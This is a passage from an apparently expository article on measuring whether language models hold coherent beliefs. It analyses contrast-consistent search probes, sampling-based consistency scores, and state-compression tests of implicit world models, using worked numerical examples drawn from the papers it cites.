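2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each. Then subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Without this normalisation, the clearest difference within each pair would be its last word.
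3. Train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let p⁺ be its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the loss and leaves the model unchanged.
4. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, since both should equal the probability that the answer is "Yes". Answer "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

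The average is above 0.5 whenever p⁺ is larger than p⁻. A probe that outputs 0.91 and 0.90 therefore answers "Yes", although its outputs are badly incoherent. The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers stands for "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct answers and reported the better one, so a reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. (They also describe how conjunctions could settle this without correct answers.)

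### The two terms of the loss

For each contrast pair, the loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term, for consistency, is the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the two outputs. The second term is for confidence. Training minimises the average of the two terms' sum over all pairs.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
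| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The confidence term exists because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has perfect consistency and is useless as a classifier. But with this term added, the total loss no longer measures coherence. In the valve example, the undecided agent (0.5 and 0.5) and the decided agent (0.9 and 0.1) are equally coherent but get very different totals. An incoherent pair of outputs, 0.9 and 0.3, also gets a lower loss than the coherent 0.5 and 0.5.

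Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe giving the same output for every text would get its lowest loss by outputting 0.4, which is incoherent. This happens because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. They correct this by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The top two rows of the table then both total 0.65, but a constant output of 0.4 or 0.6 still gets a lower loss than 0.5.

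Burns and colleagues suggest that the confidence term can also count as a consistency condition, the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. This doesn't work for credences. An agent with credence 0.5 in "open" and 0.5 in "closed" gives probability 1 to "open or closed", which is all the law requires. The suggestion makes more sense if the outputs are truth values, because 0.5 would then be a third value between true and false. Even so, the original term is lowest when both outputs are 0, which violates the law because neither answer is true. It is highest when both outputs are 1, which violates a different law, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The term favours one output of 1 and one of 0 only in combination with the consistency term.

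### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. CCS had a mean accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own zero-shot answers, which were given without worked examples and corrected to balance the two possible answers. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. These means exclude T0, a model whose training included nine of the ten datasets.

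CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the UnifiedQA model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was promising evidence that activations can hold correct answers that the output lacks. However, the unusual format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

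### Why any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

The argument for CCS was that truth has a consistency structure that few other features in a language model share. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has this structure, as the loss expresses it. Let h be any such feature, for example one that is 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

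1. The two outputs sum to 1 for every question, so the consistency term is 0.
2. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the smaller output is 0 and the confidence term is 0.
3. The loss is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so no probe can do better.
4. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is h, so the probe's answer to each question is simply the value of the feature.

This probe would output "Yes" for both "Are cats mammals?", which has 14 letters, and "Are cats birds?", which has 12. Its loss on each would be the lowest possible.

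A second theorem covers probes with imperfect losses. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both outputs for each question with 1 minus their value flips the probe's answers without changing its loss. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The answer switches from "Yes" to "No", but the sum is still 0.1 away from 1 and the corrected confidence term is unchanged.

The proof works because the loss checks each question separately, without relating the answer about mammals to the answer about birds. Rules that connect questions, such as those for "and" and "or", would exclude the letter-counting probe. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to remain even with such rules, because a language model can also represent what other people believe. The beliefs of a political group or a fictional character could satisfy every consistency rule without being the model's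 own.

The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. The sigmoid function approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, and a linear probe may be unable to compute whether a question has an even number of letters. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

### What the probes found

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. A normal CCS probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each text and trained probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of the probes identified the added word every time.

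In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. A probe could get the same result by responding to whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's view matched the one in the answer, so the probes may not have detected an opinion at all.

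A third experiment avoided this difficulty by never stating Alice's view of the text being classified. The prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, misclassified any text about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answer as Alice would for new texts about companies, while performing well on other topics. This is the most worrying of the three results, because Alice's answers form a coherent pattern that differs from the truth on one subject.

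The effect varied between models. For a version of the language model T5 trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes followed it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, also found weaker effects overall and could not reproduce the anti-capitalist experiment on three other models.

### How much the consistency term contributes

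Burns and colleagues tested a method without the consistency term, which should do worse than CCS if CCS works because truth is consistent. The method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most. Its accuracy was 70.1%, nearly as high as that of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA also gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would, and concluded that the consistency condition has little effect.

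But PCA has no consistency term only in a narrow sense. Let X and Y be the positions of the two activations along some direction. Laurito and colleagues expand the variance that PCA maximises, which after normalisation is the average of

(X − Y)² = (X² + Y²) − 2XY.

The part in brackets is large when both positions are far from 0, which they interpret as confidence. The remaining part is positive when the positions have opposite signs, which they interpret as consistency. PCA therefore rewards both properties, as CCS does. Positions of 2 and −2 give 16, while 1 and −1 give 4, although the positions in each pair are exact opposites.

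In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested each term by training probes with that term alone. They used Llama 2 and five datasets on which CCS worked well. The table gives average accuracy.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
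| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Probes trained for confidence alone nearly matched those trained with the full method, while probes trained for consistency alone did much worse. Schouten and Bloem also changed the training so that probes could not settle on the useless solution of outputting 0.5 for every input. The consistency-only probes still did poorly, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that solution.

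They argue that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and that the direction separating true from false is often one of these. In directions with little variation, every output is close to 0.5, so the consistency term is small even though the probe barely separates the two answers. For example, totals of 0.1 and 0.05 before the sigmoid give outputs of 0.525 and 0.512, and a consistency term of only 0.0014. Totals of 3 and −2 give outputs of 0.953 and 0.119, which separate the answers clearly, but the consistency term is larger, at 0.0052.

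Schouten and Bloem therefore want the sum of the totals to be small relative to their size. One such measure is (X + Y)²/(X² + Y²), which is 0 for exact opposites and 2 for identical values. It gives 1.8 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, and multiplying both totals by ten would not change either figure. The ratio thus comes closer to measuring consistency separately from confidence. Schouten and Bloem's own versions have exact solutions, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights.

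The table above uses activations from the answer word, where the contrast between true and false is especially prominent. When they instead used activations from the full stop after it, PCA fell to between 51% and 56% on the comparisons, cities and Amazon datasets, while CCS and their new methods stayed above 90%. The consistency condition can therefore matter when truth is not the most prominent difference.

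### Changes to the loss and the data

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had already replaced the two terms with an explicit trade-off. Their loss rewards distance between the two positions, X − Y, and penalises a midpoint far from 0, with an adjustable weight on each. One setting produced directions similar to those of CCS. A better setting averaged 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS, but they chose it using the correct answers. Probes with random weights averaged 63.9% in the same tests, so CCS training added only about 7 percentage points to the accuracy of untrained probes on contrast pairs.

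Laurito and colleagues changed the normalisation instead of the loss. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel whatever distinguishes true from false. They group the pairs by what remains, such as the added word, and normalise each group separately. With random added words, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% on Mistral-7B, and the accuracy of PCA from 51% to 81%. This normalisation did not help when the wording of the instructions changed the model's answers. Asking the model to answer as a careful professor raised PCA's accuracy from 66% to 79% with or without the new normalisation, so removing distractions doesn't identify whose beliefs a probe has found.

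Prominence is still a problem in newer tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied CCS, PCA and several prompting methods to Llama 3.1. On a set of public statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases. Wen and colleagues found a related weakness in Internal Coherence Maximization with the poems about the sun.

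Canavan and colleagues also tested unbalanced data, such as computer commands that are nearly all safe. The normalisation step may be one reason CCS would struggle on such data. If "Yes" is the true answer to every training question, subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes the effect of the answer being true along with the effect of the word "Yes".

Another test by Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political value judgements. A good method should give the value judgements intermediate scores, but the CCS loss discourages this. For a question with no definite answer, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are appropriate, but they add 0.25 to the loss, while an arbitrary 0.9 and 0.1 add only 0.01. None of the methods they tried did well on all three kinds of test.

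Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use CCS outputs to score a model's internal consistency. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one that opposes it, and append "Yes" and "No" to each in turn. Their Contradiction Index is the product of the two "Yes" outputs plus the product of the two "No" outputs. Lower values are meant to indicate less contradiction.

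The index also depends on confidence. If a probe coherently gives p to the safe statement and 1 − p to its negation, the index is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.18 when p is 0.9. One of the paper's examples has outputs of 0 and 0.63 for the safe statement and 0.07 and 0.21 for the harmful one. Neither pair sums to 1, yet the index is 0.13, better than the 0.17 in the paper's example of clear separation. The paper's second score, Polar Consistency, distinguishes these two examples, so the index should not be used alone. The scores respond somewhat to meaning. In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07.

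### From a low loss to a world model

A low CCS loss shows that some direction in the model's activations separates the two answers to each question by a wide and roughly symmetrical gap. This is weak evidence that the model's credences are coherent, because the probe was trained to make its outputs sum to 1, and a different direction might have given quite different sums. Because the loss never compares answers to different questions, it also cannot test whether the model represents which claims follow from others, which is a large part of having a world model.

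The outputs are also poor evidence of how sure the model is. Fry and colleagues trained probes on two parts of UnifiedQA for the same set of questions. One probe's outputs looked much more confident, but its accuracy was 52.3%. The other probe's outputs clustered around 0.5, and its accuracy was 97.8%. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities.

A high loss does not show that a model lacks a view either. Burns and colleagues note that CCS works only if the model can judge the question, does so as it reads the text, and represents the result along a single direction. A high loss could also come from a model that is coherently undecided.

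Even an accurate probe may not have found the feature the model uses. Schouten and Bloem distinguish two directions. One best separates true statements from false ones, and the other is the direction in which the activations would have to move for the model to treat a true statement as false. They can differ when truth is correlated with something else in the data. Researchers can't tell from the loss alone whether the model uses the probe's direction, but they can check by shifting the activations along it and observing whether the model's answers change.

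## Scores computed from answers and actions

Many researchers score a model's behaviour (its answers or actions) instead of training probes. Behavioural scores don't need activations, so they also work on models whose developers keep the activations private. Some scores compare repeated answers to one question, some compare answers to reworded or related questions, and some compare what a model does after different histories that lead to the same situation.

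### Asking one question many times

A language model normally chooses each word at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. The name comes from a 2023 technique by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, which samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common answer.

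A closely related score is the chance that two sampled answers agree. If the model gives answer a with probability qₐ, two independent samples both give a with probability qₐ × qₐ. Adding this up over all the answers gives

expected pairwise agreement = Σₐ qₐ².

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, give the formula as

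semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. It is 0 when every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread out.

| Probabilities of the answers | Most common answer | Pairwise agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.23 |

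All three scores depend only on how concentrated the answers are, which is one meaning of confidence. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p, pairwise agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals ½ + 2(p − ½)², so it rises as p moves away from 0.5. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score on all three.

A contradiction between answers to different questions doesn't lower a score that measures only how consistently a model answers each question. If a model always answers "yes" to both "Is the valve open?" and "Is the valve closed?", its answers get a perfect score though they contradict each other. A model whose answers vary may still be coherent. If its credence that the valve is open is 0.5, for example, it might answer "yes" to each question half the time.

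Agreement among samples isn't always a good measure of credence. An agent with credence 0.7 in an answer will give that answer every time if it always reports its best guess. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, because lowering it makes probable answers more probable. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. Pairwise agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.57, although the model hasn't changed.

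Some researchers use sample agreement as a measure of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) defines a model's confidence in a statement as the share of resampled answers that don't contradict it. By this definition, a statement that no other answer mentions gets full confidence. Liu and Cohan used this measure to test whether phrases such as "I think" go with a stable level of confidence in 13 models. When they estimated a phrase's level from some of the questions in a set and applied it to other questions in that set, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. With questions from a different set, it was between 0.12 and 0.29.

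These scores are still useful for identifying hard questions. Bao and colleagues compared several of them with the difficulty of competition maths problems, which they measured by the share of other models that got each problem wrong. Semantic entropy had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with difficulty on both of their problem sets, about twice that of the model's uncertainty over individual words. The correlation was still 0.40 on one set and 0.48 on the other when they kept only problems that the model had answered correctly. Semantic entropy can therefore flag a hard problem even when the answer is right. But the length of the model's solution did about as well, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.49 over all problems, and measuring it takes only one answer. (The averages for length cover more models, so the comparison is rough.)

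### Changing the wording

A stricter test is to ask the same question in different words. Bao and colleagues wrote seven versions of each problem, for example by reordering the premises, turning the text into a dialogue or translating it into Chinese. Their score is the share of the 21 pairs in which both versions get the same answer.

In one case, a model correctly chose option E for the original problem. Across the seven versions, it chose E twice and A three times, and the software couldn't find a valid answer in the other two responses. One pair of E's and three pairs of A's match, and missing answers count as disagreements, so the score is 4 of 21 pairs, or 0.19. With only the five valid answers, it would be 4 of 10, so a good part of the apparent instability came from the format of the responses.

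This score can fall because a model gives incompatible answers to one question, such as A for one wording and E for another. It can also fall because the model is unsure and its answers vary at random. Bao and colleagues treat the score as another signal of confidence, and its correlations with difficulty, 0.56 and 0.53, were close to those of semantic entropy.

Sampling several answers to each wording would make it possible to tell the two causes apart. Suppose answer a has probability qₐ under one wording and rₐ under another. The average agreement within each wording is ½Σₐ(qₐ² + rₐ²), and the agreement across wordings is Σₐqₐrₐ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

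½Σₐ(qₐ − rₐ)².

This score is 0 whenever the two wordings produce the same mix of answers, however varied that mix is. A model that always answers A to one wording and E to the other gets 1, the maximum.

### Neighbouring facts

A model can give the same answer under every wording of a question and still deny something the answer implies. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that consistently said a railway in Maine began in the city of Belfast, in Waldo County. When asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, the model said no. After the researchers gave it a text stating that another stop on the line, Burnham Junction, is in Waldo County, it changed its original answer to Burnham Junction.

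Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines a target question with m questions about related facts:

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

Here p* is the share of sampled answers to the target question that are correct, and each pᵢ is the same share for one related question. The exponent turns the product of the pᵢ into their geometric mean, so the score doesn't shrink merely because a fact has more related questions.

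Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 facts that don't change, in equal numbers from natural science, social science, sport, and arts and culture. For each fact, a language model wrote questions related to the target question. Some ask about a property of the correct answer, some ask about a consequence of it, and some require a choice between the correct answer and similar alternatives. After automated checks and a vote by three experts, about eight questions remained per fact. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each target question and 10 to each related one.

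A pilot study used 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 samples. After the model was shown a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Deferring to a unanimous group isn't incoherent in itself, because others' answers are evidence. But the result shows that perfect agreement among samples is a poor guide to how easily new information will change an answer.

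The main experiment tested whether the neighbour score predicts this better. It covered four models and used only facts that each model had answered correctly in every sample, so all the facts had the same self-consistency. The table gives accuracy on the facts in the bottom and top 35% by neighbour score after the model saw one piece of misleading context, either from a simulated peer or from a cited source. Before the misleading context, accuracy was above 99% in every group.

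| Model | Peer, low score | Peer, high score | Source, low score | Source, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

The difference is about 8 to 12 percentage points in every comparison, so the score contains information that self-consistency lacks. It is less clear that this information concerns coherence, because facts with high scores were also easier and better known. Their median popularity was about 7 out of 10, compared with about 4 for facts with low scores. The models may have resisted misleading context on the high-scoring facts just because these facts appeared more often in the training data.

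The formula also counts correct answers rather than consistent ones. A contradiction between the target answer and the answer to a related question lowers the score because at least one of the two must be false, but any other error lowers it too. A model whose answers about the target are all false scores 0, even if they are consistent with each other. A single related question that the model always gets wrong also brings the score to 0, even if the mistake is compatible with all its other answers. If the model instead gets that question right once in ten samples and seven others right every time, the score is 0.75.

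Greater stability doesn't have to come from greater coherence either. Xu and colleagues trained a model to give the same answers with and without distracting text, without comparing its answers to different questions. On 100 newly learned facts, its average accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two standard training methods. They acknowledge that this training could also make a false belief harder to correct.

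### Different histories that lead to the same place

On a regular street grid, driving one block north and then one block east leads to the same corner as driving one block east and then one block north. The same turns are available from there, so a model with a good map should treat the two routes alike. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests. Both assume a world with a finite number of situations, called states, and fixed rules for how each step leads from one state to another.

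Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether a model's next step was legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 to show how little this check can prove. The board has seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, and players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two boards can also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before some sequence is legal on one and illegal on the other. The new tests therefore use longer continuations.

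- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples continuations that the model considers possible after one history and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. A single rejection means that the pair fails. Compression precision is the share of pairs that pass.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal after the first history but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences the model draws that are real.

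A model that accepts every continuation after every history passes the compression test but has a recall of 0. A model that treats every history as unique fails the compression test.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on directions between intersections in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. For two of the three training sets, they took starting points and destinations from taxi records. One of these sets used the shortest routes, and the other used the shortest routes under simulated traffic. The third set consisted of random walks.

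| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time, although it failed the compression test for nine in ten states. Its performance collapsed when the researchers forced it to take detours. The model trained on random walks did much better on detours.

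The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games had a compression precision of 0.00, compared with 0.98 for one trained on synthetic games. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' choices, the championship model completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic model. The tests revealed a weakness in the championship model that was not visible from checking whether its next moves were legal.

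The tests measure agreement with the true map, so a model with a coherent but mistaken map could also fail. To check for this, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a map that fitted each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets where possible and added false ones only when a route required them. It allowed at most four streets leaving each intersection and none longer than half a mile, and within these limits it failed to fit 1,987 of 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. The resulting map had streets whose directions contradicted their labels. This is good evidence that the model had no single map, although the algorithm adds streets one at a time and a more thorough search might fit more routes.

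### The probability threshold

A transformer gives every possible next step at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues use a threshold, ε, to decide which continuations a model "accepts". A model accepts a continuation if it gives each step a probability above ε. They normally set ε at 0.01 but also tried other values. The results below are for the random-walk model.

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
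|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

As the threshold falls, the model accepts more continuations after every history, so it treats equivalent histories alike more often but eventually stops distinguishing different states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model has an incoherent map at every threshold. That is convincing for the two models trained on shortest routes, whose distinction recall never rose above 0.34 in these tests, but less so for the random-walk model, which does fairly well on all three measures at a threshold of 0.0001.

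The threshold also makes the score depend on how the model's probabilities are spread. Suppose a model assigns a turn a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after an equivalent route. At a threshold of 0.01, the pair fails even though the two probabilities are almost the same. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 would pass because both are above the threshold.

Researchers do not need a threshold if they can ask the model directly. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. They described the same set of possible arrangements in two ways and asked whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats, but its compression precision was only 0.21. These failures are plain contradictions, because the model called a statement possible given one description and impossible given an equivalent one.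 The models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

### Learning from a few examples

A model might store an accurate picture of the world without using it for new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model relies on when it learns a new task. Its "inductive bias probe" examines the model's behaviour, unlike the probes in the previous section, which examine activations. For Othello, it works as follows.

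1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to every possible board.
2. Train a copy of the model on a few games, each labelled with the number of the board it leads to.
3. Use the trained copy to predict the numbers for other games.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and see which games tend to get the same prediction.

One score, R-IB, measures how often two games that lead to the same board get the same prediction. Another, D-IB, measures how often games that lead to different boards get different predictions. On the published scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while one with no training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not led the model to rely on the board. Further tests suggested that the trained models grouped boards by which moves were legal next, which was all they needed for their original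 task.

The same study trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, but after further training to predict gravitational forces, its force predictions did not follow Newton's law. The formula that best described them also changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The Othello version doesn't need a probability threshold because it compares definite predictions of 0 or 1. However, predicting random numbers attached to boards is an unusual task. A model could represent the board coherently and still favour simpler rules, so a low score is better evidence about how the model generalises than about whether its beliefs conflict.

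### Forcing an illegal move

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object that the threshold in the 2024 tests is ad hoc. They check only whether the move a chess model chooses is legal. To find games in which it isn't, they have the model play an opponent that makes only legal moves, choosing each to maximize the probability of an illegal reply.

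None of Balogh and Jelasity's 24 models always played legally. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent. It did so in 67% of games against an opponent that played random legal moves, and in 17% when the opponent played the legal move to which the model assigned the highest probability. How well a model seems to know the rules therefore depends heavily on which games the researcher tests. They also found that, in most of the models, the board positions recovered by probes played no causal role in choosing the next move.

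This test checks whether each move is legal, but it doesn't compare different histories that reach the same position. A model would pass even if its reply to a position depended on how the game had reached it, as long as every reply was legal.

### One contradiction, several scores

The three agents from the valve example show how differently these methods treat a contradiction. Suppose each agent answers "yes" to "Is the valve open?" and "Is the valve closed?" with probabilities equal to its credences. For the neighbour score, the "open" question is the target and the "closed" question is its only neighbour. The last two rows adapt the idea behind the compression test by checking whether the agent treats the same valve states as possible under both questions.

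| Score | Contradictory (0.9, 0.9) | Undecided (0.5, 0.5) | Decided (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Agreement between the two questions | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Agreement within questions minus agreement between them | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour score if the valve is open | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Neighbour score if the valve is closed | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
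| Same states accepted, threshold 0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same states accepted, threshold 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |

Agreement between the answers to the two questions distinguishes the contradictory agent from the decided one, which agreement between repeated answers to the same question can't do. But it gives the decided agent a higher score than the undecided one, although both are coherent. Subtracting the agreement between the two questions from the agreement within each question removes this effect of confidence. For a yes-or-no question and its negation, the result equals the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the credences, which is the consistency term in the CCS loss.

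With a threshold of 0.01, the contradictory agent passes the compression check because it gives every answer a probability of at least 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.2 reveals the contradiction. The neighbour score penalises the contradictory agent whatever the state of the valve. If the valve is closed, however, it gives an even lower score to the decided agent, whose beliefs are coherent but wrong.

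## From separate answers to one score for the whole agent

Two questions are enough to reveal the agent's contradiction in the valve example, but an agent with a world model has beliefs about thousands of things. Global coherence requires a single probability distribution that matches all of the agent's credences. Local coherence requires only that each small group of credences, such as the answers from one conversation, matches some distribution, and different groups may match different ones. An agent can therefore be locally coherent and still be globally incoherent.

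### Three valves

Suppose a plant has three valves. An agent has credence 0.5 that each one is open, and credence 0.9 that any given two are in different positions. Its credences about valves 1 and 2 are coherent because they match a probability distribution that gives 0.45 to "valve 1 is open and valve 2 is closed", 0.45 to "valve 2 is open and valve 1 is closed", and 0.05 each to "both are open" and "both are closed". The same is true of the other two pairs.

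All six credences together match no distribution. A valve has only two positions, so at least two of the three valves must share one, and at most two of the three pairs can differ. The probabilities that the pairs differ therefore cannot sum to more than 2, but the agent's sum to 2.7. A bettor can sell the agent a third of a ticket on each pair for 0.90 in total. At most two of these win, which costs the bettor 0.667 and leaves a guaranteed profit of 0.233. This is also the distance to coherence by largest change, because lowering each 0.9 to 0.667 removes the conflict. (The new credences match a distribution that gives 1/6 to every arrangement except "all open" and "all closed".)

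The example adapts a story from the foundations of quantum physics. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) discusses Ernst Specker's tale of a seer who shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes. Whichever two boxes a suitor opens, one holds a gem and the other is empty. That cannot be true of all three pairs at once, so the story works only if nobody can open all three boxes. A researcher who asks about one pair per conversation has a similarly restricted view of an agent's beliefs.

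Larger checks can also miss a conflict. Suppose five valves stand in a ring, each is open with probability 0.5, and the agent has credence 0.9 that the valves in each neighbouring pair differ. These five credences about pairs sum to 4.5, but at most four of the pairs can differ. The distance to coherence is 0.1. But any four of the five credences fit a probability distribution, so a researcher who checked them four at a time would find no conflict.

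### Why a full check is hard

Computer scientists call deciding whether any probability distribution matches a set of credences "probabilistic satisfiability". *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) defines it as finding a list of 2ⁿ probabilities, one for each combination of n basic yes-or-no facts, that gives every statement its required probability. With 50 basic facts, the list has more than 10¹⁵ entries.

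Checking whether credences are coherent is NP-complete. A positive answer is easy to confirm, because any k coherent credences match a distribution in which at most k + 1 cases have any probability. A short list of cases is therefore enough to prove coherence, though finding those cases is hard. The problem also contains logical satisfiability, the standard example of a hard problem in computer science, because if every credence is 1, the question becomes whether the statements can all be true together. A fast general method for checking coherence would therefore also be a fast general method for satisfiability, and nobody has found one.

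A bettor who sells the agent one ticket on each of many pairs of valves needs to know the largest number of those pairs that can differ at once. That number is easy to find for three valves or a ring of five, but finding it for an arbitrary network is the MAX CUT problem, which is hard. The same problem makes the best division hard to find in Thagard and Verbeurgt's theory of coherence.

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes a method called column generation that avoids writing out the whole list. It starts with a few cases, finds the distribution over them closest to the required probabilities, and adds a new case only when this can improve the match. The method can still be slow in the worst case. Researchers who design their own questions can avoid the problem by choosing events that distinguish only a few cases.

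### Checks on a few propositions at a time

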